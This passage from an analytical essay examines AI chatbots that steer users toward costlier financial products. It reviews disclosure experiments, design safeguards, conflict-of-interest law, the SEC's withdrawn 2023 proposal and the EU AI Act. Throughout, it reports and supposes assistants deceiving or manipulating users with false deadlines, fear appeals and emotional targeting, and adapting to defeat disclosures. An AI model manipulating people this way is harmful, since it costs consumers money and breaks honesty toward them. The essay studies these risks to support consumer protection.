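The table compares these results with the disclosures in the book and fund experiments. For books, influence means the rise in sponsored choices compared with a neutral chatbot. For funds, it means the drop in correct choices when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

| What people were told | What they were deciding | Reduction in the chatbot's influence |
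|---|---|---|
| It is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Opinion on a policy | None detected |
| Its goal and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Opinion on a policy | About 50% |
| AI can be prompted to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | Political opinion | 46% |
| Which books it promotes (Salvi and colleagues) | Which book to get | 17%, possibly chance |
| The bank's bonus depends on the choice (Greubel and colleagues) | Which fund to buy | 3%, possibly chance |

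Chance alone doesn't explain the gap between opinions and purchases. Halving the influence would have cut sponsored book choices by about 17 percentage points and raised correct fund choices by about 15 points. Both figures lie outside the experiments' margins of error.

Vagueness also cannot fully explain these results. The bank disclosure was vague, but so was the general warning that worked in politics. Readers in the book experiment were told exactly which titles the chatbot was promoting, and that helped little.

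I find it more plausible that skepticism needs something to fall back on.

Someone who learns that a chatbot is arguing for a policy can return to her earlier opinion. But an investor who can't compare the two funds may follow advice she distrusts, because she has no earlier answer to return to. Researchers could test this by telling half the investors which fund is being promoted and, independently, giving half of them a calculator that shows each fund's final balance. If naming the promoted fund helped only those with the calculator, that would support this explanation.

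The label's wording may also matter, which would be easy to test by replacing the familiar "Sponsored" with "We told this chatbot to talk you into this book." The political results may also overstate the protection, because people who know that a chatbot tried to persuade them may not want to admit that it worked. An experiment in which changing one's mind had real financial consequences would help settle this. Orchinik and Rand included a donation decision in one study but averaged it with four questions about attitudes.

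### When disclosure makes the advice worse

These experiments kept the chatbot the same and changed only what people knew about it, but an adviser may also behave differently once the client knows about a conflict of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. Those advisers suggested higher values when the estimators knew about this incentive than when they didn't. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and did worse with the disclosure than without it.

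Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may feel less guilty about giving biased advice because the client has been warned. They may also exaggerate because they expect clients to discount what they say. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore again found that disclosure made advice more biased in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), but Ismayilov and Potters found no such effect in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps* (2013). Sah (2019) found that disclosure can improve advice where professional norms put clients first.

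Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the adviser less but felt more pressure to comply, partly because refusing could look like an accusation of bias. They felt less pressure when the disclosure came from someone else, or when they could decide in private or change their minds later. A bank's app could easily provide all three conditions.

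A disclosure could ease the consciences of the people who set a chatbot's sales target, though the chatbot itself has none. A system that keeps whichever messages sell best would also learn to compensate for the disclosure without anyone intending it. If a disclosure card halved sales, the system would start favoring the messages that still worked on people who had read it. The policy experiment couldn't detect this, because the chatbot had no information about which card a participant had seen. A provider should therefore test a disclosure again after the assistant has had time to adapt to it.

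### Delays, confirmation steps and thinking first

Finance Magnates' *AMF Finds Mobile Investing Apps Cut the Process to Under 10 Clicks* reports that the French markets regulator, the AMF, checked 14 mobile investment providers. At most of them, a customer could invest in fewer than ten clicks, which the regulator said might reduce the time people spend thinking.

A cooling-off period gives some of that time back, either by delaying a purchase or by letting the customer cancel it afterwards. Delay should work best against pressure that fades. Of the CFD broker's customers who traded within a day of a message, half did so within 1.35 hours, so a one-day wait would outlast much of the impulse. Delay would do less to correct a mistaken belief. If an assistant has convinced the woman with $100 a month that Fund A is cheaper, she will probably still think so tomorrow. None of the experiments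 described here tested a cooling-off period against an AI adviser.

The wait costs a long-term investor little. At 6% a year, investing her first $100 a week late costs her about 12 cents in expected growth, while choosing Fund A over Fund B costs her about a dollar on every payment. The larger risk is that the delay leads her to give up. If she invests $100 a month for 30 years, she will have about $94,500 in Fund B or $93,600 in Fund A, but only $36,000 if she leaves the money in an account that pays no interest. One customer who gives up because of the delay therefore loses about as much as 60 customers who choose the wrong fund combined. If the funds' annual fees differed by half a percentage point instead, she would lose about as much as seven such customers.

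A right to cancel avoids most of this problem, because customers who are sure can invest at once. The provider would have to waive its charges on cancellation, including A's 3% exit charge, but it could return the investment at its current market value. If it had to refund the original amount instead, customers could wait to see whether the market fell and cancel only if it did.

An Ontario Securities Commission review "found promise" in requiring a confirmation step before high-risk trades, according to Investment Executive's *Gamification that's good for investors*. That finding came from a survey of existing research and practice, and the regulator recommended more research, according to the law firm BLG's summary, *OSC's Latest Report On Gamification* (2026). People can stop reading warnings they see too often. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on "alert fatigue" among physicians.

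A stronger version makes users think before they see the advice, for example by choosing a fund themselves first. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions they have reduced overreliance on AI more reliably than explanations have, but three of them failed in a study of 373 people making psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. Nobody seems to have tested them against manipulation in a longer chat. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating or cumbersome.

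In the two-fund experiment, choosing before hearing the chatbot's advice might have protected the larger investors, who mostly picked the right fund without help. But the smaller investors mostly picked the wrong one, so choosing first could have made many of them stick with it when the chatbot was right. A provider should know how often its customers are right on their own before it asks them to choose first.

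Any such step also has to be hard to get around. AMF's *Dans un paysage de l'épargne de plus en plus digitalisé* reports that some firms let clients change their answers to suitability questionnaires freely and often. A customer can then keep changing her answers until the app lets her buy.

### Costs side by side

For a choice like the one between A and B, the most promising safeguard is to show how much money the customer would end up with in each fund. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Customers can compare two figures, $96.03 and $97.02 for each $100 paid in, more easily than they can check a written argument about purchase and exit charges.

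Ordinary software should calculate those figures, because an assistant with a sales target might leave out a charge. The app should show them before the customer buys, even if she doesn't ask. This would delay a hurried user by a few seconds and wouldn't make honest advice less convincing. The display still needs a trial with real investors, since people may ignore a table of numbers, as they seem to have done in Ontario's 2024 experiment.

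If the provider chooses which funds to include in the comparison, it can steer users toward Fund A by showing it beside something worse. A fairer display would always include the cheapest available fund that tracks the same index, though users would still have to decide how much risk to take.

### Rewards for spreading risk

Designers can also use the features that encourage trading to encourage caution. The Ontario Securities Commission (2026) tested this with more than 4,000 Canadians, who each divided a hypothetical $10,000 among eight stocks. Some saw a live score out of 100 for diversification, or how widely they had spread their money. Others set a diversification goal and tracked their progress, compared their score with other people's on a leaderboard, or earned badges for reaching certain levels.

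All four features increased diversification, by between 3.5% and 4.5%. Wealth Professional's *OSC research finds gamification can support better investor decisions* reports that these gains were relative to a control group and statistically significant. They were small, and would raise a portfolio's score from 60 out of 100 to about 62 or 63. The participants risked no money of their own, and the announcement doesn't show whether they would keep diversifying once the score or badge was gone. A broad index fund would spread the risk much further than any division among eight stocks.

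Still, the result shows that what a feature rewards matters as much as the feature itself. Likewise, badges for taking risks were the only game features that increased risk-taking in the AMF's experiment. A diversification score also barely slows users down, since anyone in a hurry can ignore it. The Ontario regulator concluded that rules on gamification shouldn't prevent such beneficial uses.

### Control over personal data

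Turning off personalization altogether can make advice worse. An assistant needs the amount the woman invests each month to work out whether A or B is better for her, but it doesn't need information about her fear of ending up poor like her mother.

A more useful control would let her decide how the assistant may use each fact. She could let it use her income, debts and monthly payment to compare products, but not use her worries or payday to choose its arguments or when to make them. Some facts would be hard to sort. Her age affects how much risk she can take, but the assistant could also use it to open a sales pitch.

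Few people will want to go through a long list of such settings. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, warns in *Understanding online choices, preferences and welfare* that tools meant to give users control can annoy them and overload them with choices. It considers these tools more likely to be worthwhile on commercial services that have an incentive to keep people online and use features that create pressure or encourage habits. Trading apps that send constant alerts seem to fit that description. Users who never open the settings will keep the default, so the provider should leave emotional targeting off unless someone turns it on.

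Users also learn little about any particular answer from a general notice about personalization. *Sensed but Not Told* makes this point about systems that adapt to a user's physical signals, where a disclosure can reveal the practice without revealing when or how the system adapted a given reply. The assistant could instead accompany each recommendation with a list of the facts it used, and let the user remove one and ask again. Researchers could give this option to a random group of customers and check whether they chose better funds, as well as whether they felt more in control.

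### A second opinion

GPT-5 mini talked investors into the worse fund, but it almost always identified the better one when the researchers asked it to. For a choice with a right answer, a second opinion can therefore come from an equally capable model that hasn't been instructed to sell. A customer could paste both funds' charges and her monthly payment into another assistant and have an answer within a minute.

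People who don't suspect manipulation have little reason to check for it, and most readers in the sponsored-book experiment never noticed the sales pitch. A separate AI could monitor the conversation for them. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) found that private warnings from such a monitor greatly reduced manipulation, though people also became somewhat less likely to follow honest advice.

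An assistant with no stake in the answer is also hard to find. *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that early robo-advisers presented themselves as neutral applications of financial theory, though many platforms also earned money from their own funds or, like Ally and Schwab, from customers' cash. An assistant from another company may have its own advertisers. Even an assistant without advertisers may rely on the same search results or misleading product page as the first, in which case its agreement adds little.

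People who ask several assistants may also feel pressure to go along with the majority, a risk that *More Isn't Always Better* examines. A second assistant would be more useful if it answered before seeing the first recommendation and showed its calculation. Asking a second assistant would waste time on most everyday questions, and it would mean sharing financial details with another company. It makes more sense for large or hard-to-reverse decisions, and the customer could share only the charges and the amount she plans to invest.

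## Legal duties and prohibitions

A provider that earns more from Fund A has little reason to add such safeguards unless the law requires them. Laws can impose duties toward the customer, restrict conflicts of interest, ban manipulation or require disclosure. How these laws would apply to an assistant that sells Fund A to the woman with $100 a month often depends on what kind of company runs the assistant.

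### What a broker or adviser owes her

Suppose the assistant belongs to her broker. Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires a broker that recommends an investment to act in the customer's best interest, without putting its own interest first. The broker may still profit from the sale. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) acknowledges that a broker inevitably has some financial interest in what it recommends.

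A regulator could win a case under this rule without showing that the assistant bypassed the woman's reasoning. It could point out that A leaves her with $96.03 of each $100 and B with $97.02, and that the broker had to consider costs and alternatives. The broker's best defense might be that it didn't know how much she planned to invest, since A is better for someone with $40 a month. That defense is much weaker if the assistant is linked to her bank account, because the data that help the broker persuade her also make it harder to claim an honest mistake.

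The rule applies only if the broker makes a recommendation. In the 2019 release adopting the rule, the SEC said this depends on the circumstances, including whether a message could reasonably be seen as a "call to action". The more closely a message about a security is tailored to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. "Buy Fund A" clearly counts, and a payday notification telling the woman that she has $100 to spare and that Fund A would suit her probably does too. A list of popular funds shown in the same form to everyone is less likely to count, though the Massachusetts court left that question open in the Robinhood case.

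Personalization therefore tends to bring a message under the rule, but a company can personalize without naming a product. On payday the assistant could write "Ready to put your money to work?" and open a screen with A at the top. The broker would say she chose the fund herself. The SEC notes that brokers often provide services that involve no recommendation. Regulation Best Interest doesn't cover those services, though other rules do, including the general ban on fraud.

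Under the fraud rules, a broker that recommends a security must disclose facts such as its own "economic self-interest" in the sale. The SEC settled cases under these rules with Morgan Stanley in 2003 and Edward Jones in 2004. Both firms had promoted funds without disclosing payments from the companies that ran them. An assistant with a hidden instruction to sell A would be in much the same position. This kind of case would be hard to bring if the provider had told the woman that it earns more from A.

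A registired investment adviser owes her a broader duty, which covers the whole relationship and forbids the adviser from putting its own interests ahead of hers. The nearest real parallel to Fund A and Fund B is from 2019, when the SEC settled with 79 advisers that had reported themselves. They had put clients into versions of mutual funds that charged an extra marketing fee when cheaper versions of the same funds were available. The fee often went to the advisers, their employees or related companies. The settlements returned more than $125 million to investors.

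Those clients had bought dominated options, so the harm was easy to calculate, but the SEC faulted the advisers for not adequately disclosing that they would choose the more expensive version. The cases don't settle whether an adviser could have continued doing so after a clear disclosure.

Since July 2023, the UK's Consumer Duty has required financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, even when the firms make no recommendation. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. A UK regulator could therefore object to the payday screen as well as to a sentence naming Fund A. If the firm's sales records showed that most people investing $100 a month were ending up in the wrong fund, the firm would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The duty binds only firms that the Financial Conduct Authority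 regulates, so it doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots.

### When a chatbot company becomes an adviser

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 broadly covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Because coverage depends on what a company does, a company can't avoid an adviser's duties just by stating that it isn't an adviser. OpenAI makes such a statement for ChatGPT's finance feature.

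Publishers can be exempt from registering as investment advisers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exemption to a man who sold investment newsletters, largely because his advice was impersonal and every subscriber got the same text. A chatbot that gives everyone the same explanation of index funds resembles that newsletter, but one that reads a woman's bank balance and tells her to buy a particular investment because she can spare $100 looks much more like an adviser.

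The provider could argue that it sells a general tool, that the user decides what to ask, and that most conversations have nothing to do with securities. If the user pays no fee, a regulator would also have to argue that advertising revenue or some other benefit counts as compensation. It is uncertain how a court would weigh these arguments.

Even without an adviser's duties, the company would be subject to the federal ban on fraud, which applies to anyone involved in the offer, purchase or sale of securities. State consumer protection laws could apply too. These laws would cover the false deadline and perhaps the undisclosed exit charge, but they wouldn't require the company to recommend the better fund.

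### The SEC's attempt to regulate the technology

On July 26, 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have covered persuasion by brokers and advisers whether or not they made a recommendation. The commissioners approved the proposal three to two along party lines, according to the fund industry's trade body, ICI. The rule would have applied when a firm used a "covered technology" in dealing with investors, which included any algorithm or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes", according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2023).

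The law firm Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI* describes the steps the proposal would have required. Before using a technology, and periodically afterwards, an investment firm would have had to look for conflicts of interest that the technology could create and determine whether any of them put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's. If any did, the firm would have had to promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effects. It would also have had to keep records of these steps.

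Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, saw the conflict of interest in the software's objective. The SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* gives his example of an app that learns a customer's color preferences. As a child, Gensler always wore green while his identical twin wore red, and he might now respond less well to green prompts. An app that avoids green for such a customer may be helping him pay attention to a good decision, or it may be raising the firm's revenue. The color is harmless either way, so an inspector would have to examine what the software is optimizing.

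Gensler saw a conflict wherever a firm's software optimizes for the firm's interests and "not solely for yours". In the earlier formula, a conflict exists whenever k, the weight on the provider's revenue, is above zero. With the two invented funds, a firm that set k to 0.5 would still have recommended the low-fee fund. It would have had to identify and document the conflict, but probably not remove it. A firm that set k to 1 would have recommended the high-fee fund and would have had to change its system.

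A firm could eliminate the conflict over Fund A by refusing the extra payment. It might instead neutralize the conflict by keeping the payment but removing sales revenue from the assistant's objective, then using paired tests like those auditors use to check whether the advice stays the same whichever fund pays more.

*SEC Proposes New Conflict of Interest Regime for Predictive Technology*, from the trade publication Chief Investment Officer, reports that the proposal did not let firms disclose a conflict instead of eliminating it. The SEC argued that disclosures for software that learns each investor's behavior might have to be long, highly technical and constantly changing. The two-fund experiment later supported the SEC's doubts, since even a short, simple disclosure gave investors almost no protection.

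The proposal could also have covered conflicts of interest that involve no particular fund. An adviser that charges a percentage of the assets it manages gains when a client moves her retirement savings out of her employer's plan and into an account it manages. A company that offers both brokerage and advisory accounts gains when she picks the more profitable kind. An app could encourage either choice through its layout and timing.

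### Why the proposal drew so much opposition

Mark Uyeda, one of the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, called it "breathtakingly broad". In *Statement on the Proposals* (Uyeda, 2023), he pointed out that the SEC itself accepted that a spreadsheet with embedded financial calculations would be a covered technology. The same definition could cover a simple calculator or a tool for projecting retirement savings. A firm would have had to evaluate such a tool and document why it posed no conflict, even if this was obvious.

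This objection is strong in the case of the woman choosing a fund. Her best protection is seeing what she would end up with in fund A and in fund B, and the calculator that shows her this would probably have fallen under the rule. A small firm might have dropped the calculator to avoid the paperwork. Uyeda expected the rule's cost and vagueness to discourage firms from using automation in general, which would have raised the price of advice or reduced its quality.

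Uyeda also thought the rule was unnecessary. The SEC had adopted Regulation Best Interest only four years earlier, along with guidance on advisers' fiduciary duty and a requirement that firms give clients a short summary of their services and conflicts. Uyeda thought another set of procedures would encourage firms to tick boxes.

Gensler answered that the existing duties mostly apply to advice and recommendations, so investors may lack protection when an app influences them in other ways. The SEC added that software can repeat a conflicted decision across a firm's whole customer base very quickly. It was also concerned that firms would unintentionally build their own interests into data or software and never notice the conflict. For example, an assistant trained on sales figures could favor Fund A without anyone having instructed it to.

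The two sides were closer on the payday screen than they sounded. Uyeda accepted that if some interactions fell outside Regulation Best Interest because they weren't recommendations, the SEC should have narrowed the proposal to that "perceived gap". The SEC's list of alternatives included nearly the same thing, a rule limited to brokers' use of technology in interactions that involve no recommendation. That rule would have covered the screen with A at the top but not calculators used in giving advice. It would also have needed a narrower definition of technology, since many calculators operate without recommending anything.

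Commissioner Uyeda also complained that the SEC had recently made a habit of proposing extreme rules and then adopting quite different ones that the public had never seen in full. Firms that disliked the 2023 text therefore couldn't be sure what they were really commenting on.

On June 12, 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency doesn't intend to issue final rules on any of them and would have to start with a new proposal if it returned to the subject. In withdrawing the proposal, the SEC made no finding that apps are harmless or that existing duties cover them. The withdrawal also left those duties unchanged, because the rule would have applied in addition to them.

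The same decision ended a plan that, according to the law firm Proskauer, would have required brokers to expose certain retail orders to competition in auctions before a trading firm could fill them itself. Many trading apps have an incentive to get customers to trade because trading firms pay them for orders. The auctions might have reduced those payments and so weakened the incentive. Proskauer expects that the spread of AI tools may eventually lead the SEC to act again, but with a rule of a very different scope.

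Even the 2023 proposal would not have covered many of the assistants people now use, because it applied only to brokers and investment advisers. A chatbot company that was neither could have kept optimizing its answers for revenue.

### European bans on manipulation

The EU's AI Act applies to chatbot companies as well as financial firms. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. An authority must show that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision and led them to make a choice they otherwise would not have made, and that this choice caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

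The false deadline probably meets the first part of this test. It is deceptive, and an authority can show that it changed people's choices if the provider's trials show that it persuades people who would otherwise have bought B. Significant harm is harder to show. Over 30 years at 6%, Fund A leaves the woman about $965 worse off, or roughly 1% of her savings, which many people wouldn't call significant. An authority might instead add up the losses of everyone who saw the message, since the article also mentions harm to groups, but it is unclear whether many small losses would satisfy the test.

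Most of the other messages would be even harder to challenge. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, aren't manipulative in themselves, and a company would surely describe the fear appeal as ordinary marketing. The word "purposefully" also seems to suggest that someone chose the technique, so it is less clear whether the Act covers tactics an assistant learned during training. But the article covers effects as well as objectives, and the preamble doesn't require an intention to cause significant harm, which gives an authority some basis for acting against such an assistant.

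A second ban in Article 5, with the same harm threshold, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It fits the payday-loan experiment better than the fund example. A customer in serious financial trouble is vulnerable because of her economic situation, and an expensive loan could do her significant harm within weeks.

EU rules on financial contracts concluded at a distance set a lower threshold. Directive 2023/2673, which member states have had to apply since June 19, 2026, bars firms from designing online interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise distort their ability to decide freely. One of its examples is giving one option more prominence than others. An authority could use this against a screen that pushes option A without proving significant harm. But every screen puts some option first, so the authority would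 still have to explain why this order went too far.

The directive also lets consumers ask for a human when a firm uses online tools such as chatbots or robo-advice. This right helps people who don't understand an answer or have an unusual problem, but it does little about a conflict of interest if the human earns the same commission, as the professional advisers in the two-fund experiment showed.

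Consumers usually have 14 days to withdraw from a distance contract for financial services. This right does not cover products whose price depends on market movements outside the firm's control, such as investment funds. The exclusion stops people from waiting to see whether the market falls before deciding whether to withdraw, but it also removes the cooling-off period for the woman who buys Fund A. A right to cancel at the fund's current value would have avoided both problems.

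Article 50 of the AI Act requires much less than these bans. An assistant must make clear that it is an AI, unless that is obvious. It can comply and still recommend Fund A without revealing that its provider told it to. In the British experiment on campaign chatbots, this kind of label had no detectable effect on persuasion.

### New rules or existing duties

New York's Department of Financial Services has asked companies about AI agents that deal with consumers, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). The request, issued shortly before December 7, 2026, covers the agents' uses and risks, their data and training, controls on what they do, and cybersecurity. The department has found that consumers use agents to compare prices and manage their finances, and that financial institutions use them to give personalized advice. It plans to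 use the companies' answers in developing policy, and they could help determine whether AI needs its own rules.

The regulators also want to know who pays when an assistant recommends a credit card or bank account, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026). A list of payments would help, since outsiders currently have to guess at many of these arrangements. But to tell whether the payments changed the advice, the department would also need to know what each assistant optimizes for and whether its recommendations change when the payments do.

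Kaitlin Asrow, the department's acting superintendent, has so far started from existing law. In a speech on June 26, 2026, Asrow described the agency's work on how to apply its long-standing consumer protections to AI agents, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*. Federal banking agencies spent the year leaving such agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach, as Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

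Another New York agency, the state's Gaming Commission, has proposed barring all gambling licensees from using AI to tailor their offers, according to *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers* (Tupikova, 2026). Such a rule is simple to apply because the regulator needs to show only that a company tailored an offer with AI, without proving manipulation or tracing a customer's losses to a message. Gamblers lose money on average, so an offer that gets someone to bet more is rarely good for them.

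The same ban would be a mistake for investment advice. It would stop an honest assistant from using the woman's $100 a month to work out that fund B is better. A company could also obey the ban and still do harm by recommending fund A to everyone.

Supporters of relying on existing duties can point out that a duty of loyalty applies regardless of the technology used. A broker may not push the worse fund through a salesman, a letter or a chatbot, and a judge can apply that rule without defining AI or manipulation. New definitions also become outdated, and the one the SEC proposed in 2023 covered calculators but not general-purpose chatbots.

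Their opponents have the better argument about who owes these duties and when. The duties depend on whether a company is a broker or adviser and, for brokers, on whether it made a recommendation. Those distinctions made more sense when customers had to speak to a person to get personal advice. Now they can get it on a screen, from a company that is neither a broker nor an adviser and that stops just short of making a recommendation.

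A legislature could close much of this gap by extending the old duty to any company that uses a customer's personal information to influence her choice of a financial product. The company would have to keep its own earnings from changing what it shows her. This rule would cover the payday screen and the general-purpose chatbot but not an ordinary calculator, and it would allow tailoring that helps the customer. A regulator could test compliance by varying the payments the company receives and comparing what it shows. The rule would not cover the misleading argument for Fund B if B paid the provider no more than A, so laws against deception would still be needed for that case.
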